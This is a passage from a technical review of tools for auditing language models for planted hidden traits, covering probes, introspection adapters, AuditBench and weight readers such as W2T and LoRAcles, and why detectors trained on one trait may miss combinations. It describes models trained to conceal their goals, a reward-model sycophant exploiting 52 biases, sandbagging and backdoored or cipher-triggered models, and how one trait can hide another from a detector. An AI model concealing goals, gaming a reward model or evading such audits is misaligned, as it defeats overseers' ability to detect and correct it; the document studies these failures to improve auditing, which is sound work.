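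At their best layers, the six single-concern probes all reached 100% accuracy and the dilemma probes averaged 94.2%. The test sets were tiny, with as few as four examples per dilemma type, and picking the best of 16 layers inflates the accuracies.

Reblitz-Richardson then found that the directions of a dilemma's two concerns accounted for about 12% of the dilemma probe's direction, compared with 4% for concerns that the dilemma did not involve. This suggests that the direction for a dilemma between care and authority is not simply the sum of the directions for care and authority.

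The single-concern probes could still detect most dilemmas, because a probe needs only enough of a shift along its own direction to cross the threshold, and many different directions can separate the same two groups. The dilemma probes also had just 16 pairs of training sentences for 2,048 weights, so part of the other 88% may be noise. The experiment did not run the care and authority probes on the dilemmas, which would settle the question.

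Even closely related properties can need separate probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes for different types of deception in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Some pairs of probes gave similar scores, some gave unrelated scores, and some gave scores that moved in opposite directions. If a model deceives in two ways that have opposite effects on a probe's score, one could hide the other, as rudeness hid flattery in the worked example.

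### Properties that coincide in training

Apart from interference, a probe can learn the wrong property if that property usually accompanies the intended one in its training data.

Suppose every flattering reply in a training set is long and every other reply is short. Flattery shifts the activations by 1 along one axis and length shifts them by 5 along another, so the positive examples are at (1, 5) and the negatives at (0, 0). The widest-margin direction is (1, 5), scaled to w = (1/26, 5/26) so that the positives score 1. A short flattering reply then scores 0.04 and a long non-flattering one scores 0.96. The probe classifies its training data perfectly but mostly detects length.

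Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this happens. The widest-margin rule selects the smallest weights that separate the classes, and a property that varies a lot needs only a small weight. They propose whitening, which removes the correlations between the activations' dimensions and rescales them so that every direction varies equally.

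Whitening depends on training examples in which the unwanted property disagrees with the label. In one of their simulated cases, the unwanted property has five times the scale of the intended one and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. Their formula for large datasets then puts the intended property's contribution to the whitened probe's score at about 0.97 and the unwanted property's at about 0.02. As the agreement approaches 100%, both contributions approach 0.5.

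Whitening gave mixed results on real data. In Waterbirds, a benchmark for classifying birds in photographs, the background usually matches the type of bird. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which negation words are the misleading clue.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies what happens when two properties always coincide. In a simple game, a language model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always opposite with rivals but always the same with allies, so a probe trained on conversations with allies could be learning either one.

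One model, trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on its conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair of examples in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a stored copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright. Still, its result shows that the model's activations contained the truth, even though the first probe's result suggested they didn't.

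Testing on more conversations with allies would not have exposed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes both scored 100% on new ally conversations, then 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. An auditor likewise can't determine from a perfect score on single-trait models which of two coinciding properties a detector has learned. The models in *AuditBench* all combine a trait with concealment, so a flattery detector trained on them and the base model might partly detect concealment. It could then miss a model that flatters openly and falsely flag one that conceals something else.

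Published lie detectors have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. In the first, a model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the right answer breaks this rule and a wrong answer follows it. In the second, the false answer is more likely than the true one. In the third, the false answer matches the private belief of the character the model is playing. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A simple probe passed all three after it was trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions.

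It isn't always clear which property a probe should detect. von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a medieval physician, and wanted probes to flag the character's false statements because they could mislead a user. *Position* considers a very similar case, a medieval peasant, and treats a flag as a false alarm because the character isn't trying to deceive anyone. It reports that existing deception probes often flag such role-play, sarcasm, and translations of someone else's lie. The same probe output could count as a success in one study and an error in the other, so an auditor has to define the trait before judging the probe.

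The training data for *Telling FIBS* show how to separate two properties once both have been identified. Many of the conversations contain an initial answer and a follow-up in which the model states whether that answer was truthful. The data include all four combinations of honest and dishonest answers and follow-ups, so a probe that learned to recognise a dishonest first answer would misclassify many of the follow-ups. The equivalent training set for two traits would include models with neither trait, each trait alone, and both traits. Single-trait training leaves out the model with both.

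## Adapters trained to report one trait, tested on a model with 52

A probe returns a score for one property chosen in advance. A self-reporting adapter makes the model answer in words, so its output format allows it to name several traits, including ones outside its training set. But its training examples may have trained it to name exactly one. Shenoy and colleagues tested this most directly by training an adapter with one trait label per model, then using it to question a model with 52 related biases.

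### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Their adapter builds on Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method of Goel and colleagues. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small language model, each to bring one topic into its answers when the user's message opened with a particular code. One copy talked about basketball if the code began with 432, and otherwise answered normally. They set 100 copies aside for testing and trained a single adapter A on the other 4,660 to minimise

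loss(A) = −(1/n) × the sum over all n copies of log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

Here qᵢ is a question about the training topic of copy Mᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer for that copy, and P is the probability that the copy gives that answer with the adapter attached. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 adds −log(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.92 to the loss. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so the right answer depends only on the copy's fine-tuning.

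The method worked well on new topics. A judge model scored the answers from Qwen3-4B copies at an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for the same question without the adapter. The average fell only slightly, to 4.66, when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. In these tests, the adapter was trained and tested on models with one trait each, and all the traits were of the same kind.

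The method failed when the kind of trait changed. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to supply the headline, using 8,760 copies that had each learned 100 invented news stories about one event. It scored 4.22 on its own task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, both close to the scores without any adapter (1.00 and 1.21). Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the small and uniform training data.

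If one model had both a favourite topic and a memorised news event, the topic adapter would therefore probably miss the event, even if the two traits didn't interfere with each other. Goel and colleagues also note that fine-tuned models in real use often change in many ways at once.

The adapters could not learn to report triggers either. When Goel and colleagues trained them to name the code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five language models. Goel and colleagues speculate that an adapter might only need to set off a version of the behaviour to name the topic, whereas to name the code it would have to work backwards from whatever circuit recognises it.

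### One label per model

Shenoy and colleagues published their introspection adapters in April 2026. They kept the same loss but used a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained on more kinds of trait, from secret triggers to harmful role-play. Each training model has about 100 different questions but only one label, a first-person sentence such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

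Accuracy rose with model size and with the variety of traits used in training. In smaller models from the Qwen3 family, the share of answers that correctly described a new trait of a familiar kind rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. At 14 billion, training on seven kinds of trait instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On *AuditBench*, whose traits resemble the training set much less, it rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. More variety therefore partly fixes the weakness that Goel and colleagues found.

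A further training stage tries to discourage invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues hold back a tenth of the traits, let the adapter describe those models, and have a judge model score each description from 1 to 10. They then form pairs of a good description y⁺, with a score of at least 7, and a worse one y⁻, at least two points lower. The true label counts as a 10, and descriptions of unrelated traits count as a 1. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

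loss = −log σ(β × [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]), where g(y) = log P(y) − log P₀(y)

P₀ is the probability of a description before this stage, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls the strength of the training. At the start both values of g are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as good descriptions become more likely and bad ones less likely. This stage raised the rate of correct reports in every category tested.

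Every training model has a trait, though, and every preferred description names it, so neither stage includes an example where the right answer is "nothing to report". The adapter will probably report traits that aren't there too often, as with the image classifiers that saw only positive labels.

The labels would also be a problem if the training models had several traits. If a training model flatters users and sabotages code but its label mentions only the flattery, a true report of the sabotage would count as made up, and preference training would make such reports rarer.

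One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments comes close to this situation. They started from a model that already had an *AuditBench* trait, such as praising everything that Anthropic researchers show it, and fine-tuned copies of it to have one more trait each. They trained an adapter on these copies with labels that named only the added trait. When they attached the adapter to the starting model, it reported the unlabelled trait in 8% of answers for one such trait and 10% for another. When they instead trained an adapter in the usual way and then planted the same traits, it reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. Leaving a trait out of the labels therefore removed more than half of the adapter's correct reports, but not all of them. This experiment used no preference training, which might have reduced them further.

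### Sixteen biases out of 52

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. If its scores contain systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit them. Researchers at Anthropic built a model organism of this problem for an auditing game, and a later team rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B. This "reward-model sycophant" learned a long list of supposed reward-model biases and to cater to them. For example, a fictional research summary that Sheshadri and colleagues use as a template describes language models adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong because reward models give such recipes high scores.

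The sycophant was trained first on invented documents about the biases, then on demonstrations of the behaviour, and finally with preference training that discouraged it from disclosing its aim. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the resulting model has 52 behaviours that all serve one hidden goal, a high score from the reward model.

The model answered 100 general questions about its behaviour. It explicitly admitted 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that it had generalised to without direct training. Per-trait recall rose from 4% to 31%, but both results would have counted as successes under any-match scoring.

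Auditors need detectors trained on single traits to work on combinations, and this experiment tests that. Shenoy and colleagues left sandbagging models and models with added distractor traits out of this adapter's training set, so it was never trained on a model deliberately given a combination of traits. It still recovered a good part of the 52 traits, which shows that single-trait training doesn't restrict an adapter to one trait per model.

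It is harder to tell why the other 36 biases were missed. The trainers tried to teach the model 52 biases, but without a check of which ones it expresses, some of the 36 may be traits it rarely or never shows. Recall for the traits the model does have could therefore be well above 31%. Other biases may be present but hidden by stronger ones, or 100 questions may be too few to reveal them.

The count of 16 could also be too high, since chance matches are more likely with 52 traits on the list. Running the sycophant without the adapter shows how much the adapter adds, but not how often the traits the adapter usually invents happen to resemble one of the 52. Shenoy and colleagues could have measured this by attaching the adapter to the base model and counting matches against the same list. They also didn't count the sycophant's false reports, so we don't know how many accompanied its 16 true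 ones.

The adapter never made the model state its goal. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that such adapters can surface many behaviours without revealing the root cause, and suggest that the goal is less salient than the behaviours it causes. The training labels may also matter, because none of them explains several behaviours by a common aim. A few include a motive, as in "I downplay fire risks to cause harm", but only for a single behaviour. The sycophant had also learned to conceal its goal in particular.

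An auditor might still work out the goal from the list by asking what the 16 strange habits have in common. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams in the original auditing game identified the hidden objective, so the inference is possible for people with suitable tools.

### How single answers become a list

An adapter that names one trait per answer can still produce a list if an auditor asks many questions. If a model has two equally strong traits and each answer names one of them at random, ten answers have a 99.8% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5¹⁰) of including both.

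More generally, a trait that appears in a fraction p of answers will appear at least once in n answers with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 questions, a trait named in 2% of answers has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, and a trait named in 0.1% of answers has a 9.5% chance. These figures are illustrative calculations that assume the answers are independent. In practice, similar questions will tend to produce similar answers, so 100 questions probably give less information than 100 independent draws.

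Very different rates could lie behind the same count of 16. In the table, both sets of rates are invented.

| Assumed rate for each trait | Expected traits after 100 questions | After 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37% for all 52 | 16 | 51 |
| 3% for 16 traits, 0.01% for the other 36 | 16 | 19 |

If the first row resembled the sycophant, the adapter would have access to almost every bias, and the auditor could find them by asking enough questions. If the second row did, the auditor would be practically unable to find most of them. A graph of biases found against questions asked would distinguish the two cases, because the curve would still be climbing steeply at 100 questions in the first but would have flattened in the second.

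False reports accumulate in the same way, so an invented trait that appears in 2% of answers also has an 87% chance of getting onto the list. An auditor could require at least two mentions. This would not keep out inventions that recur often, but it would cut the chance of listing one that appears in 0.1% of answers from 9.5% to 0.5%. It would also cut the chance of listing a real trait that appears in 2% of answers from 87% to 60%.

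Adapters do report the same false traits repeatedly. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on nine models that an attacker might produce, which refuse harmful requests in plain text but comply when the request and the answer are in cipher. Another language model grouped the adapter's answers and condensed them into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine models got a correct guess in at least one attempt. In an example that the judge marked correct, the second guess was that the model complies with requests uncritically. Ranking by frequency alone had put one of the adapter's common inventions first, that the model plays down medical emergencies.

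This way of condensing answers also suits single traits better than combinations. The summarising model is instructed to treat patterns with low counts as noise, which could remove most of a long list. It is also limited to five guesses, so recall on the sycophant would be at most 5 of 52, even if the adapter named every bias.

An auditor would do better to compare how often the adapter reports each trait on one model with how often it reports that trait on others. If claims about medical emergencies appear in 2% of answers on every model, that rate is no evidence that a particular model has the trait. Shenoy and colleagues made this comparison for the sandbagging models, but only for one type of claim.

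### What a score on *AuditBench* means

Shenoy and colleagues put a result from *AuditBench* first. Its 56 models acquire their traits from either sample conversations that show the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. The concealment training either only rewards evasive answers or also penalises the original confessions.

A language model agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool. The agent is told that the model has a specific planted behaviour. After 25,000 tokens of work, it must reduce its findings to ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter as its tool, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best of the other tools that read the model's internals.

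With any-match scoring, the 59% could come from an adapter that names a single trait well or from one that could list dozens. The ten-guess limit would also cap recall on the sycophant at 19%.

Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter produced at least one correct description on 50 of the 56 models. That standard is even more lenient, since a model counts as a success even if all the other descriptions of it are wrong.

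Sheshadri and colleagues have since revised the benchmark. Many of the models whose training penalised confessions finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. This happened because, on average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models whose training penalised confessions and repeated their experiments.

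The revised benchmark still has one planted trait per model and accepts any match among ten guesses. Its best tool scores 58.0%, and the agent without any extra tool scores 35.5%. With the best tool, a helper model writes many document openings, and the suspect model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. The revised comparison of 13 set-ups doesn't include introspection adapters, and the 59% appears to come from the earlier models, so the two best scores can't be ranked. Boëlle and colleagues report that adding merged models to an adapter's training raises its rate of correct answers on the benchmark by 4.7 percentage points, but they used a different measure and a smaller language model.

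The choice of tool mattered least on the hardest models, which were trained on sample conversations and then penalised for confessing. On these models, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. An average over all 56 models hides such differences between groups, and an auditor rarely knows which group a suspect model resembles.

### The cost of false reports

Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapters are most likely to report traits from the training set when tested on the base model. Their usual measure, the share of answers that correctly describe the trait, counts only true reports.

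Language models without an adapter also report traits that nobody planted. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed an ordinary Llama model with no planted traits to name its hidden goal. About 9% of its answers looked like confessions to seeking users' emotional attachment, and 6.5% looked like confessions to promoting itself. They then trained it on the answers of another model without planted traits, and both rates peaked at 16.5%. For the other 12 traits in *AuditBench*, the peak was at most 1.5%. Under pressure, the model often made up a goal such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, which resembles these two traits.

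The risk of a false report therefore varies from trait to trait. A confession of attachment-seeking is weak evidence because the model might produce it even without the trait, while a confession of inventing citations on AI safety is much stronger evidence. An auditor who used one threshold for every trait in a model with several would accept too many clichéd confessions or reject too many specific ones.

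False reports can mislead an investigation as well as add to its work. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that pushed the suspect model's activations towards honesty. The model then often confessed to misbehaviour it didn't have, the agent followed up these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Introspection adapters evidently produce enough true reports to outweigh this effect, at least when there is one trait to find and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A human team that had to check every item on a list of 50 might find that the true reports don't justify the extra work.

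### Asking about one trait at a time

Another way to handle combinations is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each trait instead of one open question. Shenoy and colleagues tried this with an adapter they had also trained on questions such as whether the model has a given behaviour. It answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

If that means a 10% error rate on both present and absent traits, testing a model with three of 14 traits would give 2.7 correct detections and 1.1 false reports on average. That is good enough for a short list, but with 500 candidate traits the same error rate would produce about 50 false reports. The test models also had only one trait each, so accuracy on combinations could be lower. An auditor can only ask about traits that somebody has thought of, which gives up the main advantage of free text.

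Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) take this approach with models that have many changes at once in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 adapters that members of the public had uploaded, measured how each one changed the base model's willingness to help with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and used the measurements as labels. None of these changes were deliberate. They used nine of the categories for training. Because the training and test models both had combinations of changes, with several labels per model, the study doesn't test single-trait training.

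A standard self-reporting adapter for Qwen3-14B correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" in 71.6% of cases on new models and familiar categories, compared with 64.6% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When the categories were also new, the adapter was right in 47.0% of cases, slightly below the baseline's 48.4%. A redesigned adapter, which receives the base model's signal and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs, reached 56.3%. Reporting on unfamiliar categories was therefore not easy, even with full information about every category during training.

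Yoshida and colleagues also asked for written reports on one category at a time and had a judge score their coverage and precision separately. These scores roughly measure recall and false reports, and *AuditBench* measures neither. The adapters improved the combined score over the plain model in every setting. For the simpler three-way answers, a probe on the model's activations often did as well as the adapter, so the main reason to use self-reports is what free text can add.

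### Inspecting the model or evoking a persona

Language models learn from text by and about all kinds of people, and they can play many characters, or personas. Training an adapter on hundreds of first-person confessions might teach it to evoke a persona that confesses, rather than to inspect the model. Such a persona would always confess, even in a model with nothing to confess, and the adapters behave this way on the base model.

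Some of Shenoy and colleagues' results fit this account. On Qwen3-14B, a small adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at layer 20 multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. Because those numbers are the same for every model and question, they can't contain information about a particular trait and can only switch something on. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the numbers put the model into an "introspection mode", and don't claim that the model has privileged access to facts about itself.

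The reports also depend on the adapter's training data. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless personas in that data, such as a careful medical expert, the rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless labels made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. Only one of the eight training mixtures left out the harmless personas, so part of the gap may be chance, but the result suggests that training biases the adapter towards certain reports, whichever model it is applied to.

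A persona alone can't explain the correct reports, though, because different models describe different traits when given the same adapter and questions, and many of these traits are too odd to guess. One training trait was to attach a safety label to every sentence, with a list of hazards and protective gear. Shenoy and colleagues looked at which words the model's intermediate layers were closest to producing. Even without the adapter, they found words related to this trait, but the words faded before the last layer. With the adapter, the words persisted through the last layer and appeared in the answer. This was a single example, but it indicates that the report drew on information in the model.

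The two accounts are therefore compatible. A change of persona could be how existing information reaches the output. It would also explain how an adapter gets around concealment training, since the sycophantic model learned to hide its aim as an assistant, not as every character it can play. Prasanna and colleagues found that instructions alone have a similar but weaker effect. A group of *AuditBench* models confessed in about 4% of answers under a neutral system prompt and 22% under one that asked directly.

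The persona account predicts that, in a model with several traits, a confessing persona would favour traits that are prominent or sound like typical confessions and leave out quiet or unusual ones, however many questions the auditor asked. This pattern matches the second row of the invented rates above. Tools that feed the weight difference to a separate language model, such as LoRAcles, don't depend on which persona the suspect model adopts, although the language model that writes the report has tendencies of its own.

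Retraining would be a more precise test than asking more questions. Someone could train a second sycophantic model without one of the 16 biases that the adapter reported, then ask it the same 100 questions. If reports of that bias stopped while reports of the other 15 continued, the original reports of it came from the model's training. If the second model still reported the bias, the report came from the adapter or the persona.

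## Reading traits directly from a model's weights

A weight reader never runs the suspect model, so it avoids the influence of the model's persona and the problem of inactive traits. The weights that cause sabotage are in the file regardless of the prompt. The auditor only has to give the weight reader the weight difference, which a LoRA adapter's file already contains.

### One change, many pairs of matrices

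The matrices B and A in an adapter are not unique, because different pairs can have the same product, ΔW = BA. Take a tiny adapter whose B is the column (1, 2) and whose A is the row (3, 4). The product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Doubling B and halving A gives (2, 4) and (1.5, 2), which have the same product. For an adapter of rank r, any invertible r × r matrix G produces another equivalent pair:

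(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Two adapters can therefore change a model in exactly the same way even though their stored numbers look unrelated. A network trained on those raw numbers may learn arbitrary differences in how adapters are stored instead of learning traits.

W2T, the weight reader that Han and colleagues built, removes this ambiguity before any learning starts. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, strongest first:

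ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component picks up one direction v in the matrix's input and writes along one direction u in its output, with strength σ (the singular value). Both versions of the tiny adapter give the same single component, with σ = 11.2, u = (0.45, 0.89) and v = (0.6, 0.8). W2T works in four steps:

1. A QR decomposition splits B into a matrix Q_B, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and a small matrix R_B. It splits the transpose of A into Q_A and R_A in the same way.
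2. W2T computes the SVD of the small r × r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ, then multiplies the resulting directions by Q_B and Q_A. This gives the exact SVD of ΔW without ever writing out ΔW. In Han and colleagues' timing test, it took 0.8 milliseconds instead of 73.
3. A learned layer turns each component into a token. A transformer relates the tokens that belong to the same weight matrix, and W2T adds them up, giving stronger components more weight.
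4. A second transformer relates the weight matrices to one another, and a classifier predicts the attributes.

The first two steps matter most. When Han and colleagues left them out and used the raw matrices, the scores fell almost to those of ordinary networks.

The SVD may not separate combined traits, though. If two components are equally strong, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid decomposition. An equal average of two unrelated traits, such as flattery and sabotage, could produce this case, and each component might then be half flattery and half sabotage. Han and colleagues note that W2T does not yet address merged adapters.

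### Adapters with many attributes

Han and colleagues tested W2T on three collections of adapters. For the first, they fine-tuned an image generator on 21 photographs of one celebrity per adapter and gave each adapter 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male" or "narrow eyes". For the second, they used one bird photograph and 312 labels per adapter. For the third, they trained each language model adapter on one short text with labels for 28 emotions.

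Two of the scores below are versions of F1. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all attributes, so common attributes dominate it. Macro-F1 computes a score for each attribute and averages them, so a rare attribute counts as much as a common one.

| Collection | Adapters | AUC, simple network on raw matrices | AUC, W2T | Micro-F1, W2T | Macro-F1, W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 10,177 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
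| Birds (CUB) | 11,788 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Emotions (GoEmotions) | 20,000 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The face results show that a weight reader can recognise many attributes in one adapter. However, the gap between the two F1 scores suggests that it does much worse on rare attributes, and a hidden trait is more likely to be rare. The emotion task is the closest of the three to an auditor's problem, and W2T does only a little better than chance on it. A single short text may change the weights too little for W2T to detect its emotions.

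Another experiment by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They used W2T to search for adapters trained on the same task as a query adapter, with four possible tasks. The closest match came from the right task 38% of the time when the query adapter had trained on one example, and 71% of the time when it had trained on 256. A trait that a model learned from a handful of examples may be similarly hard to find.

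None of this tests single-trait training. Every face has a sex, an age and a hair colour, so the training and test adapters all carry combinations of traits. Han and colleagues split the adapters at random, with 80% for training, and held out no particular combination. Probably few test faces share all 40 labels with a training face, so W2T does handle new combinations of that kind. But its training data will have included most pairs of attributes.

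In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) made about 65,000 adapters, each of which lets an image generator draw one invented person. They compressed each adapter from about 100,000 numbers to 1,000 and fitted a linear classifier for each attribute. Moving an adapter along one classifier's direction gave the same person narrower eyes, and they could combine several such edits with little interference.

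These results are about changing attributes, which can differ from reading them, and Dravid and colleagues report no classification accuracy. They held out 100 people for testing but, again, did not hold out any combinations of attributes. They also warn that the classifiers can entangle attributes that often occur together, such as gender and facial hair. The overlap between the classifiers' directions shrank as they added more adapters, presumably because a larger collection includes more people who have one attribute without the other.

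Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) saw such entanglement when they reused these adapters in *Adapters as Data*. Pushing an adapter along the "male" direction changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together. They also found that the 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 distinct people, so a random split can put near-copies of the same person in both the training and test sets, inflating the scores. Han and colleagues avoided this in their face experiments by training one adapter per person.

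A better test, which would need no new adapters, would be to remove every adapter for a person with both glasses and a beard from the training set, train the classifiers on the rest, and test them on the removed ones. This would show whether the classifiers can recognise the two attributes together after training on each only without the other. The other 38 attributes would still vary, so this would not be true single-trait training.

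The collection in Duszenko and Bielak's *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* might come closer. It has 100,000 image adapters covering 264 classes of concept. If each adapter has only one class, a detector that reads weights could be trained on the adapters as they are and then tested on merged pairs.

### Language models that answer questions about weights

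A classifier can identify only the attributes it was trained to predict. In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) trained language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in words.

Training the LoRAcle requires no hand-written trait labels. De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tune an adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights alone. This makes training data easy to produce, and performance rose smoothly as the number of adapters increased to 100,000.

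*LoRAcle*, the model card for a version that reads adapters of a 30-billion-parameter coding model, describes how the weights get in. For each of 48 layers, a script takes seven weight matrices and keeps the 16 strongest SVD directions of each. That makes 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors. The prompt contains a placeholder for each vector, and the script adds the vector to the model's activations at that position:

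h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Dividing v by its own length removes the singular value, so the LoRAcle receives the components in order of strength but without any measure of how much their strengths differ. This could help it detect a weak trait, because weak components among the first 16 are scaled to the same length as strong ones. But it would make each trait's share of a blend hard to estimate, since 60/40 and 90/10 blends could produce similar inputs.

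A test on 181 new adapters shows that the LoRAcle uses the weights. Its average loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right adapter's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's vectors. On average, the right vectors made each token of the answer about twice as likely as random vectors did (e^0.69 ≈ 2). Another adapter's vectors were worse than random ones because they led the LoRAcle to confidently describe the wrong fine-tune.

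The model card also warns that the LoRAcle can get an event right but attach the wrong name to it. This kind of mistake could matter a great deal when a model has several traits. For example, a LoRAcle might correctly report flattery, sabotage and a password, but wrongly report that the password switches off the flattery.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for LoRAcles on *AuditBench*, but each model in that benchmark has only one trait, so the results don't show whether LoRAcles can list several. LoRAcles' training isn't strictly single-trait, because one set of documents can contain several facts or topics.

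*Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder's model card for a development version, shows how much any-match scoring can raise a result. At least one of six answers was right for 48.2% of the *AuditBench* models, but only 13.1% of individual answers were right. The 48.2% is also slightly inflated because ceselder chose the checkpoint that scored highest on this benchmark. Using loose paraphrases of the traits as reference descriptions also raised scores, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

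De Schamphelaere and colleagues write that LoRAcles "currently only elicit the most salient behavioral changes", which makes them less useful for anything beyond narrow fine-tunes. This limitation is the most important finding for combinations. They also say LoRAcles are prone to hallucination. If the model that flatters and sabotages follows this pattern, a LoRAcle would probably report the flattery and leave out the sabotage.

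The output format could be partly responsible. The development version answers with a one-sentence prediction of what the adapter does, which leaves little room for a second trait. Asking about each trait separately would avoid this. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer short questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether they have dead neurons. They trained it only on harmless abnormalities, then tested it on trojans.

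Its answers, averaged over 13 questions, separated trojaned from clean models with an AUC of 0.93 on a standard attack and 0.81 across four types of attack. This is encouraging for detecting traits missing from the training set. But the average shows only that something is wrong with a model, and when the method caught 94% of the standard trojans, it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean models. The transformers also had only about 2,000 parameters, and Kabra and colleagues describe scaling up as the main open problem.

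### How a strong trait could hide a weak one

The limit on LoRAcles could also come from the SVD. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies tested a weight reader on weights with two planted traits of known strength.

Suppose flattery and sabotage each come from a rank-16 adapter, the two adapters use unrelated directions, and both sets of singular values in some weight matrix run from 1 down to 0.3. In an average with 80% flattery and 20% sabotage, the flattery values run from 0.8 to 0.24 and the sabotage values from 0.2 to 0.06. A reader that keeps only the 16 strongest components of that matrix receives all of the flattery and none of the sabotage. Training on such inputs could not recover what the truncation removed, although the sabotage might still be detectable in another weight matrix.

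W2T keeps every component, so it would not lose the sabotage this way. But it weights each component by its singular value when summing them, so sabotage would contribute only about a fifth of the total for that matrix.

When traits overlap, an SVD can mix them in the same components. Suppose flattery and deference each add one component of strength 1 to the weights, with a cosine of 0.6 between their input directions and 0.6 between their output directions. The SVD of the sum has one component of strength 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and another of strength 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The strong component lies midway between the two traits, with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and the weak one lies along the difference between them. A reader that keeps only the strong component can detect that the model is agreeable in some way, but can't distinguish a model with one trait from a model with both.

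The closest test is *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, which keeps only the strongest component of each weight matrix, runs the resulting model and asks it about its quirks. Because it runs the model, it doesn't read traits from the weights alone. *AuditBench* suits the test well because its models combine a planted trait with a trained habit of concealing it. If the trait is in the strongest component and the concealment is in the others, the truncated model should reveal the trait when asked.

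An investigating agent given ten guesses per model found the trait in 85–98% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in 18–38% on models trained on sample conversations. The high rate for document-trained models fits the hypothesis, and the low rate for conversation-trained models doesn't clearly contradict it, because those models rarely confessed even before the concealment training (10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models). The post describes the mechanism as unverified.

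The researchers then tried the model with 52 biases. Its weight differences were spread over more components than those of the *AuditBench* models, as one would expect of a model with many traits. The agent identified none of the biases with one component per matrix, and three with either two or three components.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one brief experiment, the agent had only ten guesses, and there is no result for the complete adapter. The strongest component might also have failed because it blended many biases, as in the example with flattery and deference, rather than because one bias dominated.

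Identifying even a single trait seems to require more than the strongest SVD direction from each matrix. The development LoRAcle, which never runs the suspect model, named the trait for 8.9% of *AuditBench* models with one direction per matrix. This rose to 28.6% with eight directions, 35.7% with 16 or 32, and 42.9% with 48, then fell to 32.1% with 64, twice the number used in training. The smaller differences may be noise, because the main evaluation gave 48.2% with 32 directions, compared with 35.7% here.

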